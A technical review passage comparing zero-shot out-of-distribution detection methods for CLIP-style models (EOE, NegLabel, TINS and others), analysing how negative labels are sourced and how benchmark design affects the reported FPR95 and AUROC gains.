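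Difficult classes are likely to produce many such descriptions, since their images repeatedly get low scores. Dividing the texts into groups limits the damage. ANTS splits 5,000 texts into 50 groups of 100. If ten bad descriptions fall into ten different groups, the husky's average score over all the groups is still about 0.95.

That may be why Zhu and colleagues found ANTS fairly robust to mistakes of this kind. They report excellent results as long as fewer than half of the stored images belong to known classes. On far outliers, AUROC falls only from 96.10% to 93.56% as the known-class share rises from 10% to 90%. But a few badly affected classes would hardly change AUROC, so FPR95 would be more informative.

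Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, acknowledge the same risk in their method, InterNeg, which also learns from suspected outliers. They add a filter that rejects a new text if it matches the average photograph of any known class at least as well as the class's own name does. Comparing the text only with the class names would miss some of these matches. In one of their examples, a dictionary method chose "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, because it was far from the known names, yet a photo of a triceratops matched it better than "Triceratops".

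Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, go further and build the separation into the learning. Their method, TINS, uses no multimodal model. It invents a word for each suspected outlier by adjusting the numbers that represent the word until the text vector $t$ of "a photo of" plus the word matches the image vector $v$. It does this by minimising

$$1-\cos(t,v) + \frac{0.3}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\right)$$

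where $\mu_c$ is the average image vector of known class $c$. The second term pushes the invented word away from the known classes. Adding it reduces average FPR95 on the four far sets from 9.87% to 6.68%, which suggests that contamination does cause errors in methods of this kind. The full system reaches 6.72%, about half of ANTS's original 13.31%. But TINS and InterNeg both compute the averages from photographs of the known classes, 16 per class in the main tests of TINS, so their protection isn't available to someone who has only a list of names.

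Yang and colleagues also varied the proportion of outliers, using SUN. TINS has an FPR95 of 2.47% with equal numbers of known-class images and outliers, 3.48% with ten known-class images per outlier, and 12.22% with 50. InterNeg, which lacks the second term, rises to 15.66% with 50. Both still do better than a fixed dictionary list, so learning from the stream can help even when outliers are rare, at least when known-class photographs constrain the new texts.

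The standard tests also present one set of outliers at a time, which suits a method that adapts to the images it has stored. When Yang and colleagues ran the four far sets one after another without clearing the learned texts, a version of TINS that kept only the texts ranked furthest from the known classes had an average FPR95 of 14.11%. Saving some of the displaced texts and periodically mixing them back in reduced this to 9.60%. ANTS has a further problem if near and far outliers arrive together, because it calculates one weight from all the stored images and applies it to every new image, regardless of which kind of text suits that image better.

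## The case for dictionary words

Captioning images, prompting language models and storing suspected outliers are all attempts to find names that fit the outliers. A sceptic would say that a dictionary makes this effort unnecessary, because a large and varied list of words will include something that fits most outliers. The main task would then be to leave out words that fit the known classes.

### Ten thousand weak guesses

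NegLabel, the method of *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet. It compares each word's text vector with those of all the known names and keeps the 10,000 words that are furthest away. A word's distance from the list is the 5th percentile of its distances to the known names, not the smallest, so that a single odd class name can't rule out useful words. The score is $S_{\text{sum}}$ at a temperature of 0.01, averaged over separate groups of words. Grouping reduces the total probability that so many words take from the known names. If a horse photo's similarity to each of the 10,000 words is 0.10 lower than its similarity to "horse", the words together take about 31% of the probability, but each group of 100 takes only about 0.5% when scored separately.

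Using many words can help separate outliers from known-class images even if no single word is a good guess. Suppose a word "matches" an image when their similarity exceeds some cut-off, and that each word matches a known-class image with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with a slightly higher probability $p_2$. Among $M$ words, the average numbers of matches are $Mp_1$ and $Mp_2$. The gap between them grows in proportion to $M$, while the random spread grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. As a hypothetical example, if $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 1.2%, 500 words give averages of 5 and 6 matches, and counting matches would achieve an AUROC of about 62%. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 120, and the AUROC is about 91%.

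This calculation treats the matches as independent, which they aren't. Hundreds of plant names tend to match the same photo, so 10,000 dictionary words carry much less information than 10,000 independent ones. The calculation also assumes that $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$, which is doubtful for outliers that look like a known class.

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (Ding and Pang, 2024) reports that adding 11,508 unselected nouns to CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder trained on negative prompts, raises average FPR95 on the four far sets from 31.10% to 35.60%. The paper's method, Outlier Label Exposure, sorts the nouns' vectors into 500 clusters and keeps the 50 cluster centres furthest from the known names. It then adds 150 blends of a known name's vector with the nearest remaining centre. With these 200 vectors, FPR95 falls to 24.12%.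 Clustering alone gives 31.45% and removing close words alone gives 32.73%, so neither step by itself improves on CLIPN's original 31.10%.

Ding and Pang also deleted every word that matched the name of a known class or a test outlier, which the EOE tests did not do. When they used the class names of ImageNet-21K instead of the nouns, the detector still accepted only 0.89% of the iNaturalist plants. This is good evidence that a wrong name can be enough to reject an unfamiliar image, at least for far outliers. But their 24.12% can't be compared directly with EOE's 30.09%, because they compared word lists only with each other, not with generated names, and their score depends on CLIPN's extra encoder.

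### Random words and generated names

The simplest way to test whether names are worth generating is to replace them with random words. In the bird test from *Vision Also You Need*, with EOE's score used for both lists, random WordNet words came within 0.4 points of the names that MM-OOD gets from LLaVA. LLaVA's list has 12 names per species, 2,400 in total, and the random list is presumably as long. The random words achieved 96% of LLaVA's improvement over MCM.

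The advantage that *Vision Also You Need* reports for generated names comes almost entirely from the iNaturalist plants, and another random draw could easily change it. The largest raw similarity, which uses no extra names, does slightly better than both lists, so the test is too easy to show that either list is needed. Random words may do worse on harder tests. For example, the "irrelevant" names that Cao and colleagues tried were no better than using no extra names.

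### EOE beside NegLabel

Recent papers often list EOE and NegLabel in the same table, with the same CLIP model and outliers. The first two rows below are from Xu and colleagues. The other two are from *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, in which Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran NegLabel with other word lists. The known classes are those of ImageNet-1K, and the figures are FPR95 in percent.

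| Method and source of names | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOE, GPT-3.5 | 12.29 | 20.40 | 30.16 | 57.53 | 30.09 |
| NegLabel, WordNet | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| NegLabel, part-of-speech list | 3.25 | 25.93 | 43.09 | 50.11 | 30.59 |
| NegLabel, common English words | 65.43 | 24.22 | 34.83 | 67.75 | 48.06 |

With names from WordNet, NegLabel leads EOE by 4.7 points on average, but it uses 10,000 names and EOE uses 500. NegLabel also scores images with $S_{\text{sum}}$ at a temperature of 0.01, while EOE uses $S_{\text{EOE}}$, apparently at a temperature of 1. The lead could come from the names, their number or the scoring formula.

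EOE is level with NegLabel on SUN and better on Places, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had listed so many landscapes. NegLabel's lead on average comes from plants and textures. WordNet contains many botanical names, and most of them are far from ImageNet's animals and manufactured objects, so the distance rule tends to keep them. Xu and colleagues give "genus lepidobotrys" and "dwarf golden chinkapin" as examples of selected words.

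With common English words instead of WordNet, NegLabel does about as well on scenes but accepts 65% of the plants, and its average is 18 points worse than EOE's. Xu and colleagues measured 43.02% with a similar list, still far behind EOE. The claim that any large, varied set of words will work is therefore too strong. A dictionary works well when it covers the outliers, and WordNet happens to cover one of the four standard sets extremely well.

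WordNet also has an advantage on OpenOOD's near outliers, where NegLabel did much better than EOE in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The categories of SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, which takes its own from WordNet. WordNet therefore contains the true names of those outliers, although the distance rule may remove many of those names.

### The closest thing to an equal contest

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared dictionary words with generated names using the same score, temperature and eight image-text models. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, 5,000 WordNet words give an average FPR95 of 74.6%, and the 19,600 sibling names from GPT-5.4 give 58.6%. The generated names do better with every model.

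The generated list is about four times as long, but length probably doesn't fully explain the result. The 500 names from EOE's fine-grained prompt, scored with an outlier penalty, also beat the dictionary on average, at 70.2%. EOE's far and near prompts did worse than the dictionary, so the choice of prompt matters too.

This set of outliers suits a list of siblings. Someone had originally mistaken every image for a known class, and 358 of the 655 show a close sibling of that class. The annotators also used descriptions to identify each object, one of them written by GPT-5.4, and kept only images they could name with confidence, so the set may slightly favour things that GPT-5.4 can name. On many of the other outlier sets, the sibling list did worse than EOE's 500 names, so its advantage over the dictionary here may not hold there.

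### A language model that helps to select

A language model can also help choose dictionary words instead of proposing its own. In *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee, Chen and Wu (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for broader categories that cover the known classes, called superclasses, and for short descriptions of their usual backgrounds. They subtracted the text vector of each background from that of its superclass, kept the 15% of WordNet's nouns and adjectives that were least similar to the resulting vectors, and scored images much as NegLabel does. The language model only has to describe classes it has been given, which is easier than guessing which unseen classes might appear.

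These are their FPR95 results in percent:

| Test | MCM | NegLabel | Superclasses and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K against the four far sets | 42.74 | 25.40 | 21.34 |
| OpenOOD, near outliers | 94.74 | 76.97 | 66.52 |
| OpenOOD, far outliers | 77.47 | 28.80 | 32.53 |
| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 | 6.69 | 8.69 | 6.26 |
| ImageNet-20 against ImageNet-10 | 9.46 | 8.51 | 6.56 |

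The OpenOOD rows use a harder version of the benchmark, which adds known-class images with changes in style or quality. The hybrid beats NegLabel on every test except OpenOOD's far outliers. Lee and colleagues also include kinds of words that NegLabel excludes, so some of the improvement may come from the larger pool.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the background step. On the four far sets, superclasses alone have an average FPR95 of 26.44%, slightly worse than NegLabel. Subtracting the backgrounds helps most with scenes, reducing FPR95 from 20.74% to 13.36% on SUN and from 35.80% to 26.62% on Places. A likely reason is that the vector for a category such as boats also reflects water and harbours, which makes words for such scenes look too close to the known classes. Subtracting the background would allow more of those words to be selected.

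The choice of language model hardly matters here. Across four different models, average FPR95 on the four far sets ranges from 20.18% to 22.07%, and the smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, does best.

### Distance to names or distance to images

NegLabel and the hybrid both compare texts with texts, while CLIP was trained to compare texts with images. This is why "Amauropelta", a word far from every known name, could still score higher than the correct name for a photo of a triceratops. Xu and colleagues also found cases where no single word scores highest, but many mediocre matches together receive more probability than the known names.

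Xu and colleagues instead compare each dictionary word with photographs, using the same filter that InterNeg applies to texts learned from suspected outliers. For each known class, the average of 16 photographs has to fit the class's name better than it fits the word. The researchers add up the margins over all the classes and keep the 2,000 words with the largest totals.

With this rule, average FPR95 on the four far sets is 24.12%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel. The improvement is small, but the rule uses only a fifth as many words. The improvement is also hard to attribute to the rule alone, because Xu and colleagues list a temperature of 1, whereas NegLabel uses 0.01. The rule makes even less difference once their system also learns texts from suspected outliers, when FPR95 is 14.04% with the image-selected words and 14.76% with NegLabel's.

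Peng and colleagues give another reason to doubt that words need to be far from the known names. They choose 12,000 words from the densest regions of WordNet, where many words have similar vectors, and ignore the distance to the known classes. Because some of these words may fit a known class, they subtract an estimate of what those words contribute to the total. They base the estimate on the known names' vectors with a little noise added, so the subtraction mainly changes how heavily the dictionary words count. Average FPR95 is 22.37%, three points lower than NegLabel's, and the choice of words may explain much of that improvement.

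An image test could be more useful for generated names than its small effect on dictionary words suggests. If "horse" is a known class, a rule based on distances between names scores "zebra" poorly because the names are close. An image test can keep "zebra" if photos of horses fit "horse" better. A language model could then propose lookalikes freely, and the test would remove only those that fit photos of the known classes too well. The ranking step would have to change, because it ranks words far from every class highest and would put "zebra" near the bottom. Xu and colleagues applied their rule only to existing word lists, so this remains a proposal.

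The test has limits too, because averaging photographs can hide the unusual ones, which are the most likely to affect FPR95. It also needs photographs, although four per class were enough for Xu and colleagues to beat earlier methods. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* had already noted that distance to images seemed the better criterion, and used names only because a zero-shot detector has no photographs.

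### What the distance rule leaves out

Supporters of generated names reasonably object that removing words close to the known classes also removes the names of near outliers. A detector most needs those names when an unfamiliar image resembles a known class. The weakness shows on the small ImageNet lists in the table above, where NegLabel's average FPR95 over the two tests is 8.60%, slightly worse than MCM's 8.08%. In their own tests on the same lists, Cao and colleagues improved on MCM with generated names.

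The objection is weaker when there are many known classes, because NegLabel measures a word's distance from the known names at the 5th percentile. This ignores the closest 5% of names, which is 50 names for ImageNet-1K. A word that resembles only a few classes can therefore be kept, which may explain why NegLabel still beats MCM on OpenOOD's near outliers. It could also help explain why some subtypes of known classes are kept as negative labels, a problem that *NegRefine* describes. But ImageNet-1K includes more than 100 breeds of dog, so the name of another breed is close to far more than 50 classes, and the rule would probably remove it. With only ten known classes, the 5th percentile is practically the smallest distance, so the rule removes almost every close name.

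### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same number of names from each source and repeat the test at several list lengths, because comparing 10,000 words with 500 would also measure the effect of list size. Both lists would need the same image-text model, score, temperature and grouping. The prompt would also have to match, since NegLabel writes "The nice" before each word instead of "a photo of a". The same filter would remove words that fit the known classes from both lists, with photographs available to both or to neither.

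Both lists should also drop the true outlier names, as in Ding and Pang's experiments, or both should keep them. Otherwise, WordNet has an advantage on every test built from ImageNet. Testing random words from the same dictionary would show how much the selection adds, and repeating the draws would show how much the results vary by chance, which matters because two lists from the same prompt can differ by 10 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues could do most of this by cutting their 19,600 sibling names to a random 5,000 and repeating the test on both near and far outliers.

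## Far outliers: how large the gains are and where they come from

EOE's largest published gains are on far outliers. These gains could come from GPT-3.5 generating class names that are useful stand-ins for unforeseeable images, or from names that happen to match the standard test sets.

### Little room on short lists

Cao and colleagues tested EOE with four narrow lists of known classes and 500 generated names for each list. The figures are average FPR95 in percent over the four far sets. MaxLogit is the largest raw similarity to a known name.

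| Known classes | MCM | MaxLogit | EOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 7.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 196 car models | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 101 dishes | 1.86 | 2.37 | 0.65 |
| 37 pet breeds | 1.69 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Average | 2.68 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

EOE removes 92% of MCM's errors, but MaxLogit removes 74% of them without any extra names. Most of the gap between the two comes from the food list, where MaxLogit accepts about 470 of the 5,640 Textures images and EOE about 140. On the other three lists, MaxLogit accepts an average of 0.13% of the unfamiliar images and EOE 0.07%.

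MaxLogit can't simply replace EOE, though, because it does far worse than MCM when the class list is ImageNet-1K. EOE beats both scores on short and long lists, so users don't have to work out which one suits their list.

### Three gains and an exception

ImageNet-1K leaves much more room for improvement:

| Outliers | FPR95, MCM (%) | FPR95, EOE (%) | AUROC, MCM (%) | AUROC, EOE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
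| iNaturalist | 30.92 | 12.29 | 94.61 | 97.52 |
| SUN | 37.59 | 20.40 | 92.57 | 95.73 |
| Places | 44.71 | 30.16 | 89.77 | 92.95 |
| Textures | 57.85 | 57.53 | 86.11 | 85.64 |
| Average | 42.77 | 30.09 | 90.77 | 92.96 |

The average improvement of 12.7 points describes none of the four sets well. EOE rejects about 1,860 more of the 10,000 plant photographs than MCM does, but only about 18 more of the Textures images, where its AUROC is slightly worse.

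The choice of image-text model doesn't explain why Textures is an exception. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with six other versions of CLIP and three similar models. Across all ten models, counting the original, average FPR95 improved by 10 to 23 points, but the result on Textures changed by at most 2.3 points in either direction. In the newer test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, names from GPT-5.4 made results on Textures slightly worse with all three of EOE's prompts.

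Generated names can still help with pictures of textures. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, EOE reduces FPR95 on Textures from 16.35% to 5.61%. One possible reason they help less with ImageNet-1K is that its class names already suit many of these pictures. For example, ImageNet-1K includes "honeycomb" and "spider web", and two of the 47 patterns in Textures are "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed". A generated name then has to fit better than a known name that fits quite well.

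No detector should be expected to reach an FPR95 of zero on Textures, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known class in 25.6% of the images they inspected. A detector that accepted 95% of those images and rejected every other image would have an FPR95 of about 24.3%. EOE with the true pattern names reaches 24.29%. The close match is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that EOE has little room to improve on this set with the true names and about 33 points with the generated names.

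### Do the generated names match the test sets?

Readers can check the claim that the generated names don't have to match the true classes by comparing two published lists. Cao and colleagues printed 300 names that GPT-3.5 produced for ImageNet-1K. Huang and Li assembled the four test sets for *MOS* (2021), a study of outlier detection with many known classes, and listed the categories they chose in its appendix.

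Neither paper compares the two lists, so the counts below come from a new manual comparison. A strict match means the category's name is an entry in the generated list, ignoring any qualifier in brackets, so "Desert" matches both "desert (sand)" and "desert (vegetation)". A loose match only requires the category's words to appear together in one entry, as "river" does in "Crystal clear river". The loose count includes the strict matches. The last two columns give FPR95 in percent.

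| Test set | Categories | Strict matches | Loose matches | MCM | EOE, 300 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 50 | 9 | 17 | 37.59 | 22.64 |
| Places | 50 | 7 | 17 | 44.71 | 31.77 |
| iNaturalist | 110 | 0 | 0 | 30.92 | 20.19 |
| Textures | 47 | 0 | 0 | 57.85 | 57.19 |

The strict matches in SUN are iceberg, rainforest, two kinds of desert, two kinds of forest and three kinds of waterfall. Those in Places are similar but also include glacier. The loose rule adds categories such as ocean, wave, orchard and forest path. Neither rule counts near misses like "Tropical island" for "islet" or "Crystal clear stream" for "creek".

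About a third of the categories in each scene set are therefore named in the list. If the images are spread evenly over the categories, these categories contain about 3,400 images per set. With these 300 names, EOE rejects about 1,500 more SUN images than MCM does, and about 1,300 more Places images. The matching names could account for all of these extra rejections, but confirming that would require results for each category.

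For the plants, by contrast, FPR95 falls by 10.7 points even though the list names none of the 110 species. GPT-3.5 proposed sunflowers, tulips, poppies, lavender and cherry blossom. "Desert cactus" is a broader name for five of the species, and gardeners call another, *Heliopsis helianthoides*, false sunflower. But the list has no name that close for most of the species, which include ferns, grasses and an elm. Cao and colleagues are therefore right that an exact name is unnecessary for far outliers, and Ding and Pang's experiments without the matching words also support this.

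A list that covers the right subject matter does seem necessary. GPT-3.5 listed mostly landscapes and vegetation, and EOE improves results on the three sets that consist of these but fails on the one that doesn't.

This agreement probably arises because both selections avoid the known classes. Huang and Li had to leave out anything that ImageNet-1K already covers. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), Huang, Geng and Li explain that they use only 50 SUN categories because others overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet consists mainly of animals and manufactured objects, so plants and open country are an obvious choice. EOE's far prompt asks GPT-3.5 for things with no direct relation to the known groups, which leads to similar choices. The worked example in the prompt probably also helps, since one of its answers, "river", is a category in both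 SUN and Places.

The gains on these tests are real, but they may not carry over to other far outliers. An ImageNet classifier is probably more likely to receive a photo of a tool or toy outside its classes than one of a glacier, and a list of waterfalls and sunsets does little to help CLIP reject the tool or toy. The same test sets remain in use, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still calls the Places selection a widely adopted benchmark.

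The improvement on Places is also hard to interpret. Bitterwolf and colleagues counted a known class in 59.5% of its images, and the benchmark rewards a detector for rejecting them. If that count is right, MCM rejects at least 15 known-class images out of every 100 images in Places, and EOE rejects at least 29. Some of the 14.6-point gain may therefore come from rejecting images that a user would have wanted the classifier to keep.

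### A stronger penalty helps three sets and hurts the fourth

EOE's other settings also affect Textures differently from the rest. These are the FPR95 figures for 500 names at each strength of the outlier penalty:

| Outliers | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.75$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 24.34 | 12.29 | 8.20 | 7.14 | 7.47 |
| SUN | 31.04 | 20.40 | 16.96 | 16.55 | 17.92 |
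| Places | 38.92 | 30.16 | 26.69 | 26.31 | 28.04 |
| Textures | 55.87 | 57.53 | 62.23 | 68.18 | 75.04 |
| Average | 37.54 | 30.09 | 28.52 | 29.55 | 32.12 |

It counts in favour of Cao and colleagues that they reported results for $\beta$ = 0.25 when another setting gave the best average, 28.52%. Raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.75 barely changes the average, because Textures gets 10.7 points worse while the other sets get 4 to 5 points better. If the benchmark had contained two texture sets and two scene sets, a weaker penalty would have looked best.

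The penalty can hurt because photographs of known classes often have landscapes in them. Take a dog on a beach, with an invented similarity of 0.27 to its breed and 0.23 to "Summer beach". A photo of striped wallpaper has a similarity of 0.25 to "shower curtain", its best known name, and only 0.17 to any generated name. If their average similarities are the same, the approximation from earlier ranks these two images by $s_a - \beta s_b$. The dog's lead over the wallpaper is then

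$$(0.27 - 0.25) - \beta\,(0.23 - 0.17) = 0.02 - 0.06\beta$$

which is positive at $\beta = 0.25$ but negative at $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty costs the dog more than the wallpaper because the beach names fit the dog's photo better. To keep 95% of such dogs, the detector has to lower its threshold, and then the wallpaper passes.

Making the list longer has surprisingly little effect at first. Going from 100 names to 300 at $\beta = 0.25$ changes FPR95 by about 0.2 points or less on the plants and both scene sets, partly because GPT-3.5 repeated itself. Going from 300 to 500 reduces it by 7.9 points on the plants and by about 2 on the scenes. The additional names may have included more plants, but the paper prints only the list of 300. Chance could also have contributed, since two lists from the same prompt can differ considerably.

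### Digits, sketches and blurred photographs

Generated names can also make far outliers harder to reject. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, FPR95 rises from 3.98% with MCM to 5.78% with EOE when the known classes are CIFAR-10, and from 64.45% to 68.47% when they are CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10, EOE also lowers AUROC from 99.03% to 98.20%, whereas Fort and colleagues had reached 99.95% by adding the single word "number". The two experiments may have used different versions of CLIP, but one correct name evidently worked better here than a list of guessed names.

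EOE still lowers the average share of outliers accepted across the four outlier sets used with these lists, from 15.50% to 7.01% for CIFAR-10 and from 75.11% to 62.45% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 baseline is very weak, since MCM accepts 98.42% of Places images, more than random scores would. EOE reduces this to 77.60%, but an energy score that pools the similarities to all the known names reaches 59.86% without any generated names.

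One of the largest gains is on sketches. Cao and colleagues used ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, for the known-class images and kept the same list of generated names. EOE lowers average FPR95 from MCM's 70.13% to 42.94%. This is a relative reduction of 39%, only somewhat larger than the 30% reduction on photographs.

The extra improvement probably occurs because a drawing of a dog seldom has a beach or a sunset behind it, so landscape names take little probability from the known classes but still match the plants and scenes. Textures also improves, from 77.84% to 71.00%, but remains the worst of the four sets. The test is unusual because few users would give a classifier drawings of the known classes and photographs of everything else.

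Cao and colleagues also damaged the ImageNet photographs slightly with noise, blur, simulated weather and other effects. EOE beats MCM with every kind of damage, but it doesn't always beat other scores that use only known names. With zoom blur, average FPR95 is 93.25% for MCM, 69.57% for EOE, 62.90% for MaxLogit and 60.47% for the energy score, so comparing EOE only with MCM would overstate how much the generated names help.

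### When papers disagree about the baseline

All these gains depend on measuring the baseline correctly, and reported baselines sometimes differ. With 200 bird species as the known classes, Ming et al. and Cao et al. both report that MCM accepts 9.83% of the iNaturalist images. *Vision Also You Need* reports 31.48% for what should be the same test. The table compares more iNaturalist results from *Vision Also You Need* and Cao et al., as FPR95 in percent.

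| Known classes | Score | Cao and colleagues | *Vision Also You Need* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | MCM | 9.83 | 31.48 |
| 200 bird species | MaxLogit | 0.35 | 15.31 |
| 101 dishes | MCM | 0.64 | 5.85 |
| 37 pet breeds | MCM | 2.80 | 19.48 |
| 37 pet breeds | MaxLogit | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The two papers may have used different iNaturalist images. *Vision Also You Need* cites Huang and Li's selection, which contains only plants, but describes iNaturalist as a collection of more than 8,000 species. If its sample also included animals, some of the outliers would be birds. That would explain why every method it tests accepts at least 14.8% of the outliers when the known classes are birds, while MaxLogit accepts almost none when they are pets. The paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm this, but the images seem a more likely cause than the scores because all the methods have the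 same difficulty.

Reported averages can also be wrong. For food with six generated names per class and 40 broad groups, one table in *Vision Also You Need* lists EOE's average FPR95 as 2.87%. The four results in that row actually average 1.54%, the figure in another of the paper's tables. The paper's own method, MM-OOD, scores 1.39%, so its lead over EOE is 1.48 points by the first table and 0.15 by the second.

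On the short lists, a half-point difference between two papers means very little. Even within one paper, a different sample of outliers could change the result by much more than that. Results on ImageNet-1K are more dependable. Published averages for MCM on the four far sets include 42.74%, 42.77% and 43.93%, a spread of 1.2 points, and EOE's improvement is about ten times that spread.

The results for MCM agree, but those for lists of generated names are less stable. On the iNaturalist plants, the standard deviation between GPT-5.4's far-prompt lists was 11.2 points. If two methods differ by 3 or 4 points there and each was tested with only one list, their ranking could easily reverse with another list.

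## Near and fine-grained outliers: smaller gains and a harder limit

A list of landscapes and flowers can help CLIP reject a glacier, but to reject a zebra or an unlisted species of gull, CLIP needs a name that fits the photo better than a very similar known class. EOE uses its near and fine-grained prompts to get such names from the language model. The FPR95 results below are from Cao and colleagues, in percent. MaxLogit uses the largest raw similarity as its score, and CLIPN's second text encoder had extra training on a large collection of captioned images.

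| Known classes | Outliers | MCM | MaxLogit | CLIPN | EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 9.70 | 7.80 | 4.20 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.40 | 14.00 | 13.67 | 13.93 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | 88.71 | 88.25 | – | 85.99 |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 79.40 | 80.35 | – | 73.63 |
| 100 bird species | 100 others | 83.58 | 76.89 | 73.54 | 74.74 |
| 98 car models | 98 others | 83.99 | 72.18 | 53.33 | 76.83 |
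| 50 food classes | 51 others | 43.38 | 41.73 | 43.33 | 37.95 |
| 18 pet breeds | 19 others | 63.92 | 65.66 | 53.90 | 52.55 |

EOE beats MCM in every row, but by less than on far outliers. It removes 30% of MCM's errors for ImageNet-1K and the four far sets, 19% on the two small ImageNet lists, 12% on the four fine-grained tests, and only 5% on SSB-hard and NINCO together. On the small ImageNet lists, MCM accepts an average of 11.20% of photos that show an unlisted class, and EOE accepts 9.07%. On the fine-grained tests, MCM accepts an average of 68.72% and EOE still accepts 60.52%.

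MCM is also a weak baseline for fine-grained outliers. MaxLogit, which uses no generated names, averages 64.11% and so achieves more than half of EOE's improvement over MCM. Its average AUROC is nearly equal to EOE's (81.77% against 81.82%), and it does clearly better on cars. EOE's fine-grained gain is 8.20 points over MCM and 3.59 points over MaxLogit, but Cao and colleagues give 3.59 points as the gain over MCM.

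CLIPN's fine-grained average of 56.05% is better than EOE's, almost entirely because of its result on cars. EOE, which needs no extra training, is slightly ahead on pets and further ahead on food.

Other researchers' results make the gains on near outliers look less certain. In *Vision Also You Need*, EOE did worse than MCM with ImageNet-10 as the known classes, though slightly better on average over the two small lists. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, EOE had a worse FPR95 than MCM on SSB-hard and NINCO, but a better AUROC.

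### One correct guess could explain a small gain

How much it matters that the near prompt produced "zebra", a true outlier class in ImageNet-20, depends on how many photos the improvement represents.

ImageNet has 50 validation photos per class, and the published percentages fit test sets of that size. If the tests used 50 photos per class, ImageNet-20 supplies 1,000 outliers, of which MCM accepts 50 and EOE accepts 42 on average. EOE's net improvement is then eight photos. Because 50 of the outliers are zebras, the language model could produce the whole improvement by correctly guessing that one class. Cao and colleagues don't give the per-class results needed to confirm this.

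With the lists swapped, EOE accepts about 70 of 500 outliers instead of 87. A language model given "zebra" might well propose "horse", which is now an outlier class, so correct guesses may contribute here too.

Correct guesses are legitimate, since the language model wasn't given the test classes and a correct name helps the user at least as much as a lucky wrong one. But these gains are poor evidence that wrong names are good enough for near outliers. In the fine-grained tests, the prompt is a request for other members of the same kind, so the names are supposed to match the outliers. A request for 500 kinds of pet that aren't on a list of 18 breeds probably produces many of the 19 breeds used as outliers.

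### Missing names or weak perception

An outlier can get past the detector because the list lacks a suitable name, or because CLIP can't tell that a suitable name fits the image better. The test with true outlier names roughly separates these two causes. In this table, the middle column shows how much EOE's FPR95 falls when the true names replace the generated ones, and the last column shows how much remains.

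| Known classes | EOE (%) | Removed by true names (points) | Remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93 | 13.73 | 0.20 |
| 50 food classes | 37.95 | 26.61 | 11.34 |
| 18 pet breeds | 52.55 | 23.38 | 29.17 |
| 98 car models | 76.83 | 18.52 | 58.31 |
| 100 bird species | 74.74 | 13.51 | 61.23 |

Better names would remove nearly all of EOE's error on the small ImageNet lists but less than a fifth on birds, with food and pets in between.

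A correct name is little use if CLIP can't match it to the right photos. CUB includes California, herring, western and ring-billed gulls. Suppose "herring gull" is a known class, "California gull" is a generated name, and a photo of either bird has a similarity of about 0.30 to both names. Adding the generated name should lower the known-class probability only for California gull photos, but it halves the probability for photos of both birds, so no threshold can separate them.

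"Weak perception" covers more than the image encoder, though. On cars, CLIPN has an FPR95 of 53.33%, lower than the 58.31% that EOE reaches with the true names. CLIPN changes the text side, so the vectors of the car photos must contain some information that scoring against a plain list of correct names doesn't use. A stronger outlier penalty also helps on pets, where raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 reduces EOE's FPR95 from 52.55% to 36.57% with the same generated names. Some of the error in the last column may therefore come from the score.

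Still, there is good evidence that a better image-text model helps with similar classes. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested each ImageNet photo twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with its own class removed. The second test makes every photo an outlier, often with the most similar classes still on the list. As known-class examples, they counted only photos that the model had classified correctly.

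The reported metric is precision, the share of accepted photos that belong to a known class, when the threshold keeps 95% of the correctly classified photos. Converting this to the share of outliers accepted gives about 69% for CLIP, which classified 62.1% of the photos correctly, and about 62% for LanguageBind, a later model that classified 78.5% correctly. That is a modest improvement for a 16-point gain in accuracy. Across the six models in the test, those with higher accuracy generally also rejected outliers better.

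*ClusterMine* (2025) reports a larger effect on NINCO. With a much larger CLIP model trained on different data, MaxLogit reaches an FPR95 of 58.03%, compared with 80.35% in the tests by Cao and colleagues. This 22-point improvement requires no generated names and is nearly four times EOE's improvement over MCM on the same outliers.

Combining better image-text models with better names can also help. In the newer tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, names that GPT-5.4 generated with a fine-grained prompt lowered average FPR95 on NINCO by 14 points across eight image-text models, while GPT-3.5's names lowered it by about 6 points with one older CLIP. The language model, the score and the temperature also changed, so the image-text models may explain only part of the larger drop.

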